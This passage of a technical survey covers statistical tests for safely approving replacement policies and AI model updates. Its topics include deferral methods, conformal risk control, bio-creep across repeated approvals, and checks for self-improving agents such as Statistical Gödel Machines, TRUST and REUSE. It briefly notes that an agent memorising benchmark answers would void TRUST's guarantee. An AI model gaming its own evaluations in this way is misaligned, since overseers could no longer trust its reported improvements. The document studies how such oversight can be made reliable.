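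Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations*, showed that the proof relies on a false assumption, that uncertainty grows on average by a factor of less than 1/γ from one step to the next. If a situation leads to one of two end states with equal probability, each end state gets about half the visits, so the uncertainty about it is about √2, or 1.41, times as large. With the common choice of γ = 0.95, the assumption requires a factor below about 1.05. On a standard set of random problems with γ above 0.6, they also found no combination of incumbent and data set that met the assumption everywhere.

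They repaired the proof by also requiring the new policy to look at least as good as the incumbent in every situation, according to the recorded returns. The repaired algorithm performed slightly worse than the unproven original. Another variant, which has no guarantee, performed best of the whole family.

Scholl and colleagues also calculated how much data SPIBB's guarantee needs to be useful. Their example was a simulated boat that earns more the closer it gets to a waterfall, with 25 positions and 5 actions. The incumbent's performance was 29.8 and they allowed a loss of up to 8, which is already more than a quarter. At δ = 0.05, their formula requires about 2.07 million records of an action before SPIBB may change its probability. (The paper prints 1,832,114, which corresponds to δ = 0.95.)

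The incumbent took each of its four less favoured actions only 2% of the time, so SPIBB would need about 100 million visits to a position before it could change the incumbent's behaviour there. In the performance experiments, a threshold of 7 worked best for this problem. Such low thresholds can be a sensible engineering choice, but the evidence for their safety comes from simulations. A team that wants a guarantee would do better to treat SPIBB's output as a candidate and test it on separate certification data.

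### Deferring where good policies disagree

*Policy Learning with Abstention* (Sawarni, Jin and colleagues, 2026) ends with such a test. Its method covers single decisions between two options, such as whether to treat a patient, and it may abstain, or defer, on some people.

The method splits the development data in half. On the first half, it finds the policy with the highest estimated value, called the leader, and collects every other policy whose estimated value is too close to the leader's to distinguish statistically. The permitted gap is smaller for policies that seldom disagree with the leader, because the estimated difference in value then has little noise, as with paired scores. Each collected policy then defers on everyone for whom it disagrees with the leader.

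The method uses the second half of the data to choose the best of these deferring policies, scoring each deferral as the average outcome of the two options plus a small bonus. A larger bonus leads to more deferrals. The incumbent makes the decision wherever the chosen policy defers, and the certification test evaluates the resulting mixed policy.

Sawarni and colleagues use five bonuses from 0 to 0.20, which can produce five different candidates. A higher bonus produces a candidate that overrides the incumbent less often and offers a smaller potential gain, but is easier to certify. They test the candidates from lowest bonus to highest, dividing δ equally among them, and deploy the first that passes.

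In theory, deferring speeds up learning. With a positive bonus, the bound on the shortfall from the best policy that never defers shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of records, rather than the usual 1/√n. But this result assumes each deferral earns the bonus, and the actual incumbent may do worse than a coin toss between the options. So only the final test protects against a bad replacement, and that test uses a normal approximation.

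In simulations, Sawarni and colleagues compared the method with two versions of high-confidence policy improvement and with a plain approach that tests only the policy with the highest estimated value. Over more than 2,000 repetitions at δ = 0.05, the new method's rate of false approvals was at or below 5%. With 1,000 records or more, it approved improvements most often, and the policies it approved had the largest average gain.

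With 500 records or fewer, the plain approach outperformed all the others. This is probably partly because dividing δ by five raises the normal multiplier from 1.645 to 2.33, and the plain approach avoids that by testing only one candidate. Splitting the development data in half also hurts most when there is little of it. All the data were synthetic, with only 100 repetitions per setting, so the results are weak evidence about the exact error rate in any one setting.

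### Choosing a threshold for each case

Another way to defer is to give each case a risk score and fall back when the score is above a threshold. Setting the threshold is difficult. Joshi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Controlled Post-Processing of Decision Policies*, set it with calibration data, which are separate cases with known outcomes. They start with a policy that people want to keep and a safer alternative, and try to change as few of the policy's decisions as possible while limiting the proportion of violations, which are cases where the loss reaches a fixed cut-off.

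The score estimates how much switching to the alternative would lower the probability of a violation. For each possible threshold, the algorithm counts the violations k among n calibration cases and requires

(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α,

where α is the permitted violation rate. It then uses the highest threshold that meets this condition. With 999 cases and α = 2%, up to 19 violations are allowed. The extra 1 in the formula treats the next, unseen case as if it were a violation.

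If the alternative never causes a violation, the probability of a violation on the next case is at most α. This requires only that the cases be exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information, as with independent draws from one population. If the alternative can also cause violations, the rate may exceed α, but under further conditions the excess shrinks roughly as (log n)/n.

For a replacement decision, the candidate can serve as the existing policy and the incumbent as the safer alternative. A team could define a violation as a case on which the deployed policy does worse than the incumbent would have. The incumbent can never cause a violation, so the exact guarantee applies. The guarantee limits how often users see a regression, but it does not ensure that the candidate is better on average, because a few large losses can outweigh many small gains.

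Joshi and colleagues tried the method on a system that uses chest X-rays to choose among no action, antibiotics, quarantine and further testing. Further testing never caused a loss above the cut-off. The existing policy's loss exceeded the cut-off in 4% of cases, but the limit was 2%. The method met the limit by switching 6% of cases to further testing, which raised the average loss from 0.53 to 0.63.

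### Limiting how far a policy can move

A policy that chooses among its actions at random can also defer by degrees. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, cap how much more likely the new policy π_c can make any action than the safe policy π_b. The deployed policy's probabilities are proportional to

min( π_c(a), β π_b(a) ),

where β sets the cap. In the earlier example with two adverts, the incumbent shows A and B with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and the candidate with 0.1 and 0.9. With β = 1, the formula gives 0.1 and 0.2, which rescale to one third and two thirds. With β = 0.125 the result is exactly the incumbent, and with β = 4.5 it is exactly the candidate.

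A language model can apply the cap without retraining. It draws a response from the new policy and accepts it with probability min(1, β/w), where w is the response's importance weight. If it rejects the response, it draws another. A low β can require many attempts, in which case drawing from the safe policy and adjusting the acceptance rule is more efficient.

To choose β, the method starts at the lowest value and raises it in small steps. At each step, it estimates the risk by reweighting the safe policy's records and adds a term for the worst possible loss on the next case. It stops at the last value before the estimate exceeds the limit α. Stopping at the first failure matters because the risk may rise and then fall as β grows, and a search for any passing value could pick one that passed by luck.

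The guarantee assumes that the safe policy's own risk is at most α. If losses lie between 0 and B, the expected loss of the deployed policy is then at most

α + max(α, B − α) × s,

where s measures how much the chosen β typically changes, in relative terms, when one record is replaced. With α = 0.1, B = 1 and s = 0.01, the limit becomes 0.109. The theorem uses exact weights, which are too expensive to compute, so the experiments rely on estimates.

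In one experiment, a small language model proposed sequences in a simulated version of molecule design. Without a cap, over 80% of its proposals soon broke the design rules. The method kept the rate of broken rules within the limits Prinster and colleagues chose. With a loose limit, above 60%, it found slightly better sequences than the model without a cap, probably because it wasted fewer attempts.

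### Average risk and high probability

Both threshold methods limit risk averaged over both the calibration data and the next case. The earlier tests instead give high-probability guarantees, which limit how often the calibration data lead to a policy whose true risk is above the allowed level.

The example with 999 calibration cases and a 2% limit shows the difference. Suppose the candidate alone would cause violations in 4% of cases, the incumbent causes none, and no two cases have the same score. The deployed policy's violation rate then averages 2% over many calibrations. In any single calibration, though, the rate has about a 47% chance of exceeding 2% and a 5% chance of exceeding about 2.8%. To keep the chance of exceeding 2% below 5%, the team would have to allow only 12 violations instead of 19.

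These overshoots are small because the calibration set is large and the method chooses only one threshold. The average guarantee alone would allow much larger ones. By Markov's inequality, a 2% limit on average risk ensures only that the true rate reaches 40% in at most 5% of calibrations. A high-probability guarantee that keeps the rate within 2% in 95% of calibrations does not limit it in the other 5%. If every case in those calibrations were a violation, the average rate could be as high as 6.9%.

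Prinster and colleagues regard the average guarantee as the natural one for deciding whether a policy is safe across a population, but acknowledge that it is less informative about any particular case. It suits a team that recalibrates often, because good and bad luck even out across calibrations. A team that calibrates once and then deploys the result for a year has more reason to want a high-probability guarantee, though this can mean giving up considerable performance. Prinster and colleagues used a related method with an average guarantee to filter false claims from a language model's medical answers. At the same limit on false claims, it often kept many more true claims than Learn then Test, which gives a high-probability guarantee.

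### Deferring everywhere, or at random

Each of these methods can return the fallback policy for every case. This meets the guarantee without using any measured performance, as does the test that always abstains.

| Method | When it defers everywhere |
|---|---|
| Petrik and colleagues | no policy has a guaranteed gain |
| Laroche and colleagues | the threshold is above every count in the records |
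| Sawarni and colleagues | the chosen policy defers on everyone, or no candidate passes the final test |
| Joshi and colleagues | the limit α is below 1/(n + 1) |
| Prinster and colleagues | β is at its lowest value |

With 99 calibration cases and a limit of 0.5%, for example, risk-controlled post-processing always defers, even if the existing policy made no mistakes on those cases. In the X-ray experiment, sending everyone for further testing would have caused no violations but raised the average loss from 0.63 to 3.42.

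Deferring on randomly chosen cases also lowers risk, so a low deferral rate does not by itself show that the risk score is useful. Joshi and colleagues therefore compare their method with random deferral at the same violation rate. In a version of the X-ray task with a limit of 10%, random deferral changed 22% of the existing policy's decisions and their method changed 9%. The average loss was 1.07 with random deferral and 0.81 with their method.

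They made the same comparison for a system that sends exam questions either to a small, fast language model or to a larger one that reasons at length. To keep the error rate at 30%, the scored method sent 48% of questions to the larger model and random deferral sent 63%, so the scored method used 19% less computation. At a limit of 25%, the shares were 78% and 91%, and the saving fell to 12%. The larger model got 23.4% of questions wrong, so few questions could be left to the small model under the 25% limit.

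## Approving one update after another

A team that replaces its model once will usually do so again, and each approved candidate becomes the incumbent in the next test. A guarantee for one decision does not cover a series of them, because false approvals accumulate, and so do losses small enough to fall within the tolerance.

### How errors and tolerated losses add up

Suppose a team tests 50 harmful candidates in a row, each on fresh tasks at δ = 0.05, and each is only just worse than allowed. The probability of at least one false approval is

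1 − 0.95⁵⁰ = 0.92,

and the average number is 2.5. A harmful model that passes also becomes the standard for the next test, so the next candidate has a lower bar to clear.

A team that knows it will run 50 tests can give each a fiftieth of δ, or 0.001. Each test then needs 2.5 times as many tasks for 80% power as it would at the full δ. Most teams don't know in advance how many updates they will test.

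Tolerated losses can add up even if the team never makes an error. With a tolerance of 2 points, 1,000 tasks per test and 10% disagreement between the models, a candidate that is truly 1 point worse than the incumbent has a 26% chance of approval, as calculated earlier. If 50 candidates in a row are each 1 point worse than the model they would replace, the team approves about 13 and loses about 13 points in total. None of these approvals counts as false, because each loss is within the tolerance.

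Medical statisticians call this bio-creep. It can happen in a series of non-inferiority trials that each compare a new drug with the latest one to pass. A tolerance of zero prevents it, but then the team can hardly ever approve a candidate that is equally good and cheaper. The team could also compare every candidate with the original model, which limits the total loss to one tolerance but doesn't protect later gains. If the model has improved by 10 points since the start, a candidate that loses all 10 still meets this standard.

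### Two policies for medical software

*Approval policies for modifications to machine learning-based software as a medical device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2021) looks for policies that prevent both problems. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had traditionally approved only "locked" algorithms, which cannot change after approval. Under its newer guidance (FDA, 2024), the agency can now review a "predetermined change control plan" once, and the company can then make the changes it describes without a new marketing submission.

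The models in their study diagnose a disease, and each has a sensitivity (the share of sick patients it detects) and a specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears). A new model is an acceptable replacement for an old one if it is better on at least one measure and loses no more than the tolerance on the other. Feng and colleagues call an approval bad if the new model is an unacceptable replacement for at least one previously approved model. This definition covers bio-creep, because a long decline eventually leaves the model worse than some earlier version by more than the tolerance.

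Their first policy limits the expected number of bad approvals within a moving window, such as the latest 15 time steps. It compares each candidate with the approved models from oldest to newest and stops at the first failure. This is a form of fixed-sequence testing, so every comparison can use the candidate's full error level. The comparisons use only patient data collected after the company proposed the candidate.

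The policy divides a total allowance of error, its error budget, among the tests. If the budget is 0.2, a test at level 0.02 leaves 0.18 for other tests. The policy gets the 0.02 back when that test drops out of the window. The levels within any window therefore add up to at most 0.2, and the expected number of bad approvals in the window is also at most 0.2. If the window is infinitely long, the policy never gets anything back, and later tests share an ever smaller remainder. Statisticians call the resulting loss of power "alpha-death".

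The second policy also earns budget by making progress. It runs a further test on each candidate, and an approved model that proves better than the last "benchmark" becomes the new benchmark. The policy then limits the ratio

E[bad approvals] / E[1 + new benchmarks]

within the window, so each new benchmark pays for more testing. Feng and colleagues count benchmarks here because a developer could easily inflate the number of approvals. Two models can each be an acceptable replacement for the other, one with higher sensitivity and one with higher specificity, and the developer could switch between them forever.

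They simulated both policies with a tolerance of 5 points, a budget of 0.2 and a window of 15 steps. For comparison, they ran ordinary 5% tests against the latest approved model and against the first one. In the "slow decline" setting, each proposal was 2.5 points worse than the current model on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measures switched at each step. Each step was acceptable, but every two steps lowered both measures by 1.25 points. In the "alternating" setting, the proposals improved for 15 steps, then alternated between ten steps of getting worse and ten of getting better.

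The preprint of the same paper (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) tabulates the results. The final model's sensitivity and specificity were nearly equal, so the table here gives one rounded figure for both, averaged over 50 runs.

| Policy | Slow decline | Alternating |
|---|---|---|
| No updates | 79% | 70% |
| 5% test against the latest model | 72% | 80% |
| 5% test against the first model | 78% | 75% |
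| Limited number of bad approvals | 78% | 80% |
| Limited ratio | 78% | 80% |

Each ordinary test failed in one of the two settings, but the new policies did well in both. In the slow-decline setting, the test against the latest model approved about nine updates per run, while the new policies approved about one.

Both policies slowed improvement somewhat. In another simulation, every proposal was 4 points better than the current model on both measures. Averaged over 20 time steps, specificity was 75% under the first policy and 76% under the second, compared with 77% under the test against the latest model and 79% when every update was accepted.

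The protection is also limited in time. A budget of 0.2 per window permits about 2.5 bad approvals over 200 steps. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that neither policy can control errors indefinitely without giving up much of the improvement, and suggest that human experts do a full review every couple of years. Both policies also assume a stable population, as the follow-up paper *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out.

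### No false approval, ever

A stricter target is to limit the probability of making even one false approval, however long the series. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) applies this target to AI systems that modify themselves. A Gödel machine, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003, is a theoretical program that rewrites part of itself only after proving that the change is useful. Wu and colleagues replace the proof with a statistical test.

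The number of tests is unknown in advance, so the error levels have to shrink fast enough for their sum to stay finite. One choice gives the kth test the level

α_k = δ / (k(k + 1)).

With δ = 0.05, the first test uses a significance level of 0.025, the second 0.0083 and the tenth 0.00045. The levels of the infinite sequence of tests add up to δ, so the probability of at least one false approval is at most δ, as when a team divides δ among several finalists.

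The candidates may depend on all earlier results, as long as each test is valid given everything that happened before it. The team can meet this condition by freezing each candidate before drawing fresh tasks to test it. Every test the team starts uses up its significance level, even if it fails or ends early. Resetting the count after a failure would invalidate the guarantee.

Wu and colleagues set the tolerance at zero, so there is no bio-creep. With probability at least 1 − δ, every approved change improves on the model it replaces, so the expected score never falls. With zero tolerance, approving a change that has no effect also counts as a false approval.

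In one experiment, a program for numerical integration chose among seven settings over 40 rounds. A rule that approved any change with a higher score on eight tasks adopted at least one harmful change in 76.5% of 2,000 runs. Adding a betting test at the shrinking levels reduced that share to zero and raised the final success rate from 75.8% to 77.7%, but took 8.9 times as many evaluations. Using an ordinary 5% level for every test did just as well with slightly fewer evaluations.

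The second set of simulations used artificial updates whose true effects were known. With a 5% level for every test, 3 to 4% of runs contained a false approval. The shrinking levels lowered this to 0.2% or less, but the final scores were lower in all four settings and the tests needed more data. Almost all the false approvals that the shrinking levels prevented were of changes with no effect. A team that cares only about average performance therefore has little reason to adopt the stricter target. A team has a stronger reason to adopt it when one harmful update could do lasting damage.

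### Limiting the share of false approvals

A team that makes many updates may accept an occasional bad one if most are good. It would then naturally try to limit the share of approved updates that are harmful. As shown earlier, a single test at level δ does not limit this share.

Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, use a method they call TRUST to keep the expected share of approved updates that lose ε or more at or below a chosen budget q. If a series has no approvals, its share counts as zero. TRUST is designed for AI agents that improve by rewriting their own prompts, memory, tools and workflows while the underlying language model stays the same.

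Let B be the budget that remains before round t, and R the number of updates approved so far. TRUST chooses a fraction ρ of the remaining budget to spend, and sets

- error level of the test: α = ρ × B × (R + 1), up to a fixed maximum;
- cost to the budget: α / (R + 1).

If q is 0.30 and is split equally across 30 rounds, each round gets 0.01. Before the first approval, the test runs at α = 0.01. After four approvals, the same 0.01 allows a test at α = 0.05. TRUST uses a betting test, so the wealth required for approval falls from 100 to 20.

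The discount applies because one harmful update among many makes up only a small share of the approvals. If TRUST approves a harmful update after R earlier approvals, the final number of approvals is at least R + 1, so this update adds at most 1/(R + 1) to the harmful share. The probability of approving it is at most α, so its expected contribution is at most α/(R + 1), which is exactly the amount counted for the test. These amounts add up to at most q, so the expected harmful share is also at most q.

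Before each round's test, a language model sets how much of the budget to spend, based on the proposed update and the results of earlier rounds. It gives promising updates a larger share. Poor choices can waste budget but don't affect the guarantee. In one comparison, the final score was 44.9% with this guidance and 43.8% with equal spending, a difference smaller than the combined standard errors.

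Gao and colleagues ran TRUST for 30 rounds on three benchmarks (question answering, reading comprehension and programming), with two language models and five runs per combination. The greedy rule in the table approves any update with a higher validation score. PACE is the betting rule described earlier, which limits the error of each decision separately. The last two rules follow Statistical Gödel Machines. An update is "inferior" if it brought no improvement on 300 separate test questions.

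| Rule | Inferior share of approvals | Average final gain |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 45.6% | 23.6 points |
| PACE | 1.1% | 22.4 points |
| TRUST | 2.8% | 24.8 points |
| No error ever, Hoeffding | 0% | 2.8 points |
| No error ever, Bernstein | 0% | 0 points |

TRUST reduced the inferior share from 45.59% to 2.78% and still had the highest average gain, although the greedy rule did better in two of the six combinations. But TRUST approved only 11 to 21% of the updates that would have helped, compared with 38 to 60% for the greedy rule.

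The two rules at the bottom approved a total of three updates across all their runs. The main reason is probably their wide bounds rather than their target. Even a single Hoeffding test at the 5% level, using all 200 validation tasks, would need an observed gain of more than 17 points. A fairer comparison of the two targets would use the same kind of test for both.

The guarantee is much weaker than these results. With q = 0.30 and a tolerance of 10 points, it ensures only that no more than 30% of approved updates, on average, lose 10 points or more. TRUST also compares each update only with the current agent, so it is open to bio-creep. Ten approved updates could each lose 9 points without any counting as a false approval. This did not happen in the experiments, where the largest drop during a run averaged 0.05 points, probably because the agents started with a lot of room to improve.

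The 2.78% is also based on very few errors. The reported averages and standard errors imply that only two of TRUST's 30 runs approved any inferior update. In one of these runs, half of the approved updates were inferior, and in the other, a third were.

### Reusing one benchmark in every round

Creating new tasks for every round is expensive, so most self-improving systems test all their candidates on the same benchmark. The first candidate may be independent of the benchmark's tasks, but the second usually isn't, because its design depends on how the first one scored. If a change to a prompt helps on these tasks by luck, later candidates keep the change and build on it. After many rounds, the candidates overfit the benchmark.

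Dividing δ among the rounds does not solve this problem, because each test still assumes that nobody used its tasks to design the candidate, which is no longer true.

TRUST handles reuse with an assumption. It draws tasks from the same pool of 200 in every round, and it assumes a limit on how much earlier use of a task can flatter a bad candidate. On a reused task, the average difference in score between an unacceptable candidate and the incumbent must be at most

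−ε + 2β,

where β is a number that the team chooses. In the main experiments ε was 0.10 and β was 0.01, so a candidate that is truly 10 points worse may look no better than 8 points worse on reused tasks. The test raises its bar to match, in proportion to the probability that the next task has been used before.

Gao and colleagues give no way to determine β from data. An agent that stored the answers to the pool would break the assumption completely, and the guarantee would no longer hold. The correction did seem to help on one benchmark, where the share of approved updates that were inferior fell from 23% with β = 0 to zero with β = 0.03.

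*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) avoids this assumption by restricting what the system learns from the benchmark. Its method, REUSE, returns only the decision in each round, without scores or results on individual tasks. The system may use separate development data without restriction.

This restriction limits how many different candidates the benchmark results can lead to. With one candidate per round, ten rounds of approve-or-abstain decisions have 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible histories. For a given starting point, each history leads to one particular eleventh candidate, so that candidate is one of at most 1,024 that someone could have listed before seeing the benchmark. The team can therefore divide its error level among them as it would among finalists. If the system instead received the number of tasks each candidate passed out of 1,000, there would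 be about 10³⁰ possible histories, and each would get a share too small to be useful.

With several candidates per round, the history also records which one was approved. Let K be the number of candidates per round, t the current round and p the number of approvals so far. REUSE tests each candidate at the level

α = δ / [ t(t + 1) × (p + 1)(p + 2) × C(t − 1, p) × K^(p+1) ].

C(t − 1, p) is the number of ways to choose which p of the earlier rounds ended in an approval. K^p counts the possible combinations of winning candidates in those rounds, and the extra K covers the candidates in the current round. The other factors divide δ among the rounds and the possible numbers of approvals. The levels for every candidate in every possible history add up to at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, every change REUSE approves during the run is a true improvement.

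The price is that later improvements have to be larger. For pass/fail scores, the smallest gain that REUSE can reliably detect is about

Δ_min = √( 2d ln(2/α) / n ),

where d is again the rate of disagreement and n the number of tasks. Take 2,000 tasks, 10% disagreement, eight candidates per round and δ = 0.05. In the first round, the smallest detectable gain is 2.7 points. In round 200, after three approvals, it is 6.3 points. A benchmark 5.5 times as large would bring it back to 2.7 points, which is far cheaper than 200 separate benchmarks.

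Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on a system that builds classifiers of forest types from map data. A small language model proposed up to eight changes per round for 200 rounds. They ran the experiment 30 times for each benchmark size. The table gives the average final gain in accuracy, measured on 50,000 separate examples, and the total number of false approvals.

| Rule | Gain, 2,000 tasks | False approvals | Gain, 10,000 tasks | False approvals |
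|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 7.04 points | 75 | 7.19 points | 71 |
| 5% level for every test | 6.45 points | 4 | 7.23 points | 3 |
| 5% divided among all tests | 2.35 points | 0 | 6.90 points | 0 |
| REUSE | 7.02 points | 0 | 7.19 points | 0 |

REUSE made no false approvals and ended within 0.04 points of the best rule at both sizes. With 2,000 tasks, it approved about three changes per run, while the highest-score rule approved 13, of which 19% were false. In the worst of the other search methods, 20.7% of approvals were false.

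REUSE made each step more reliable in this experiment, but the highest-score rule produced an equally good final model. Most of that rule's false approvals probably did little harm, and later changes made up for them. The benchmark also overstated the rule's final gain by only 0.43 points after 200 rounds of reuse.

The comparison with dividing 5% among all tests is puzzling. That rule tests every candidate at a level of about 0.00003. If REUSE tested eight candidates per round with δ = 0.05, its level was lower than this after its first approval, so any later change it approved would also have passed under the other rule. A higher error level in the first few rounds may have helped REUSE start well, but most of its large lead with 2,000 tasks probably came from the candidates it received rather than from how it divides the error.

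As in the HC-RLHF experiment, 30 runs without a failure are too few to confirm a 5% limit. The guarantee also needs a benchmark that was not used to build the first model. A public benchmark may not qualify, because its questions may be in the language model's training data. And if a developer changes the system in response to scores seen between rounds, the count of possible histories is no longer correct.

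### Whether a finite error budget must stop progress

Statistical Gödel Machines and REUSE both require stronger evidence as the series goes on, which might eventually stop improvement. Scrivens (2026) argues in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* that improvement must eventually stop under a large class of approval rules.

These rules classify a proposed change as safe or unsafe based on some of its features. Let α_n be the probability that the rule accepts an unsafe change at step n, and let power_n be the probability that it accepts a safe one. Scrivens requires both that the sum of all α_n be finite and that the sum of all power_n be infinite. The second condition excludes a rule that always rejects changes and any rule that effectively stops accepting them after a while.

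The argument compares how fast the two sums grow. If safe and unsafe changes can have the same features, the rule cannot lower one probability without lowering the other. Under a condition on how much the two distributions differ, Hölder's inequality gives

power_n ≤ C × α_n^b,

where C is a constant and b lies between 0 and 1. Suppose α_n shrinks like 1/n². Power then shrinks at least as fast as 1/n^(2b), and the sum of such terms is finite whenever b is above one half. Scrivens shows that a suitable b exists for every error level that shrinks like a power of n greater than 1, provided the distributions overlap enough. Over an infinite series, the rule then accepts only a finite number of safe changes on average.

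The argument fails for error levels that shrink more slowly, such as 1/(n ln² n), even though their sum is still finite. With these levels, the best classifier may meet both conditions.

Scrivens also calculates a limit for a finite number of steps. Suppose each test uses one normally distributed measurement, whose average is one standard deviation higher for safe changes than for unsafe ones. The total error budget is 1, spread over a million steps, so each test runs at a level of one in a million. Even the best test then has power of only 0.000087, so if all million changes were safe, it would accept about 87. With a budget of 0.05, the same formula gives about 8.

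These numbers assume that the separation stays at one standard deviation at every step. Running more tasks in a performance test can increase the separation. The average of 36 independent measurements has a separation of six standard deviations, and the best test at the same error level has power of 0.89, so it would accept about 894,000 out of a million safe changes.

A test can therefore keep its power as its error level shrinks if it uses more tasks. The next table shows the levels δ/(k(k + 1)), with δ = 0.05, applied to a series of candidates like the one in the running example. Each candidate is truly 3 points better than its incumbent and disagrees with it on 9% of tasks. The calculation uses the normal approximation, with fresh tasks for every test.

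| Test | Error level | Power with 1,000 tasks | Tasks for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2.5% | 89% | 780 |
| 10th | 0.045% | 44% | 1,700 |
| 100th | 0.0005% | 11% | 2,700 |
| 1,000th | 0.000005% | 1.6% | 3,800 |

With the number of tasks fixed at 1,000, power falls much as Scrivens describes. However, the number of tasks needed to keep power at 80% grows with the logarithm of 1/α, so the thousandth test needs only about five times as many as the first. If the team supplies enough tasks to keep power at 80% in every round, the sum of the power over all rounds is infinite, while the error levels still add up to 0.05. The theorem therefore does not limit a test that gathers more performance data each round.

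This does not contradict the proof. The main theorem assumes that the distributions of the features never change. An extension allows changes but requires a fixed limit on how much the safe and unsafe distributions can differ, and a growing number of tasks eventually exceeds any such limit. Similarly, Wu and colleagues prove for their own method that the expected number of approvals is finite if the error levels have a finite sum and no single test can provide more than a fixed amount of evidence. They note that this result need not hold if the evidence a test can provide keeps growing.

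The limit still matters to a team with one fixed benchmark, because the benchmark can supply only so much evidence. For this reason, the smallest gain REUSE can detect rises with every approval, and Sun and colleagues show that comparable growth is unavoidable for a class of similar rules. Progress can also stall because improvements become smaller. Detecting a gain of 1.5 points instead of 3 takes roughly four times as many tasks, which is about the same increase as tightening the error level from the first test to the thousandth requires.

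A team can also avoid the problem by limiting the share of approvals that are false, as TRUST does. Its error levels can then rise again after each approval, so their sum over an endless series of updates need not be finite.

Scrivens proposes formal verification instead, where the system accepts a change only after proving it safe. A sound proof allows no false approvals, so there is no error budget to use up. One version starts from a model with a known safety margin and accepts any parameter change too small to use up that margin. In a demonstration on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, all 50 sampled changes inside the accepted region were safe. The size of that region depended on an estimate of how strongly the model reacts to changes, so the result was not a full proof.

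Verification works best for properties that someone can define exactly, such as keeping a robot a certain distance from obstacles in a list of scenarios. Whether an update improves average performance depends on which tasks users will bring, and a team can learn that only from data.

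## When the test data misrepresent deployment

All the guarantees so far assume that the certification tasks come from the same population as the tasks the model will handle in deployment, that observations are independent, that the records are genuine, and that the score measures what matters. They also assume that the incumbent is acceptable to keep. A larger sample doesn't correct a false assumption, and it can make a wrong conclusion look more certain.

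### A change in the mix of tasks

Suppose the 1,000 tasks in the running example consist of 800 short questions and 200 long documents.

| Group | Wins | Losses | Observed gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 short questions | 54 | 14 | +5 points |
| 200 long documents | 6 | 16 | −5 points |
| All 1,000 tasks | 60 | 30 | +3 points |

The normal test approves the candidate with a lower bound of +1.4 points. If the observed gains are the true ones, the overall gain disappears once long documents make up half of all tasks, and at 70% the candidate is 2 points worse than the incumbent. Neither model has changed, and the approval was correct for the population the team tested.

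The strictest fix is to require the candidate to pass on every slice. If its loss is within the tolerance on each slice, it is also within the tolerance on any mixture of those slices. This candidate would be rejected because it fails on long documents, but the requirement also blocks many good candidates, as the earlier figures on slices showed.

Giguere, Metevier and colleagues (2022) offer a less demanding fix, called Shifty, in *Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift*. They designed it to keep a model's unfair behaviour within a limit when the proportions of demographic groups change, but the same calculation can also bound a new model's gain over its fallback. If the team knows the future proportions, it weights each observation by the future share of that observation's group divided by the group's share of the test data. If the team knows only a range for each share, it computes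 the bound for every mixture in the range and uses the worst one.

Suppose long documents will make up between 10 and 30% of future tasks. The worst case is 30%, which gives each short question a weight of 0.7/0.8 = 0.875 and each long document a weight of 0.3/0.2 = 1.5. The estimated gain falls to 2 points and the lower bound to +0.3, so the candidate still passes. If the range extends to 40%, the lower bound falls to −0.8 and the test abstains.

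Reweighting assumes that only the proportions change. If the long documents also become harder, the weights can't correct for it. Giguere and colleagues tested Shifty on census and student records that they resampled to fit this assumption exactly. Earlier methods sometimes produced unfair models after the shift, while Shifty did not. These experiments are good evidence for the calculation, but they barely test whether real shifts fit the assumption.

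The extra protection can also reduce statistical power. Giguere and colleagues report that Shifty rarely returned "No Solution Found" when it had enough data. But when *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (2026) used Shifty as a comparison method, Shifty found no solution in up to five of ten runs at a given setting.

A team often has many new tasks from deployment but no correct answers for them. In *Suitability Filter*, Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues (2025) train a small model to predict whether a classifier's answer is right from signals such as its confidence. A non-inferiority test then compares the average predicted accuracy on the new tasks with that on labelled test data, and returns "suitable" or "inconclusive". On land-use images, the filter detected every drop in accuracy of more than 3%.

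The filter's weakness is that it relies on the predictions staying accurate on the new population. Pouget and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can ensure this without assuming something about how the populations differ. A classifier that is confidently wrong about a new kind of image could pass. The filter is probably most useful for detecting when a team should pay for new labels.

### A population that keeps changing

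Suppose a candidate's advantage over the incumbent was 5 points four months ago and has fallen by a point each month, to 1 point now. The average is 3 points, so the candidate passes an ordinary test with enough data. A straight line fitted to the same figures predicts no advantage next month and a 1-point disadvantage the month after.

Chandak, Jordan and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs*, build a test on forecasts of this kind, which they call SPIN. After a search on separate development data has delivered a candidate, the test works as follows:

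1. For each past episode, use importance weights to estimate the return that each policy would have had.
2. Fit a curve to each policy's estimates over time and extend it to a future episode.
3. Flip the signs of the gaps between the estimates and the curve at random, refit, and repeat many times to measure the forecast's uncertainty. (Statisticians call this a wild bootstrap.)
4. Approve the candidate if its forecast lower bound is above the incumbent's forecast upper bound, with half the permitted error for each.

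The incumbent needs a forecast too, because its future performance is just as unknown as the candidate's.

If the world can change arbitrarily, past data can't be used to predict the future, and no such test can work. Chandak and colleagues therefore assume that every policy's performance is a smooth trend, described by a fixed family of curves, plus independent noise. This excludes sudden jumps, such as when a robot is damaged or starts a completely new task. They also assume that the policy's own actions don't cause the change, which is doubtful for a recommender system that shapes its users' tastes. Even under these assumptions, the guarantee holds only in the limit as the amount of data grows.

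In one experiment, a simulated recommender system served a user whose interests changed with the seasons. The permitted error rate was 5%. The table shows how often each method did worse than the original policy, averaged over many settings of each algorithm.

| Method | No change | Slow | Medium | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety test | 9.4% | 37.6% | 40.2% | 38.6% |
| Test that assumes no change | 0% | 19.8% | 15.3% | 11.9% |
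| SPIN | 0% | 4.7% | 6.4% | 6.6% |

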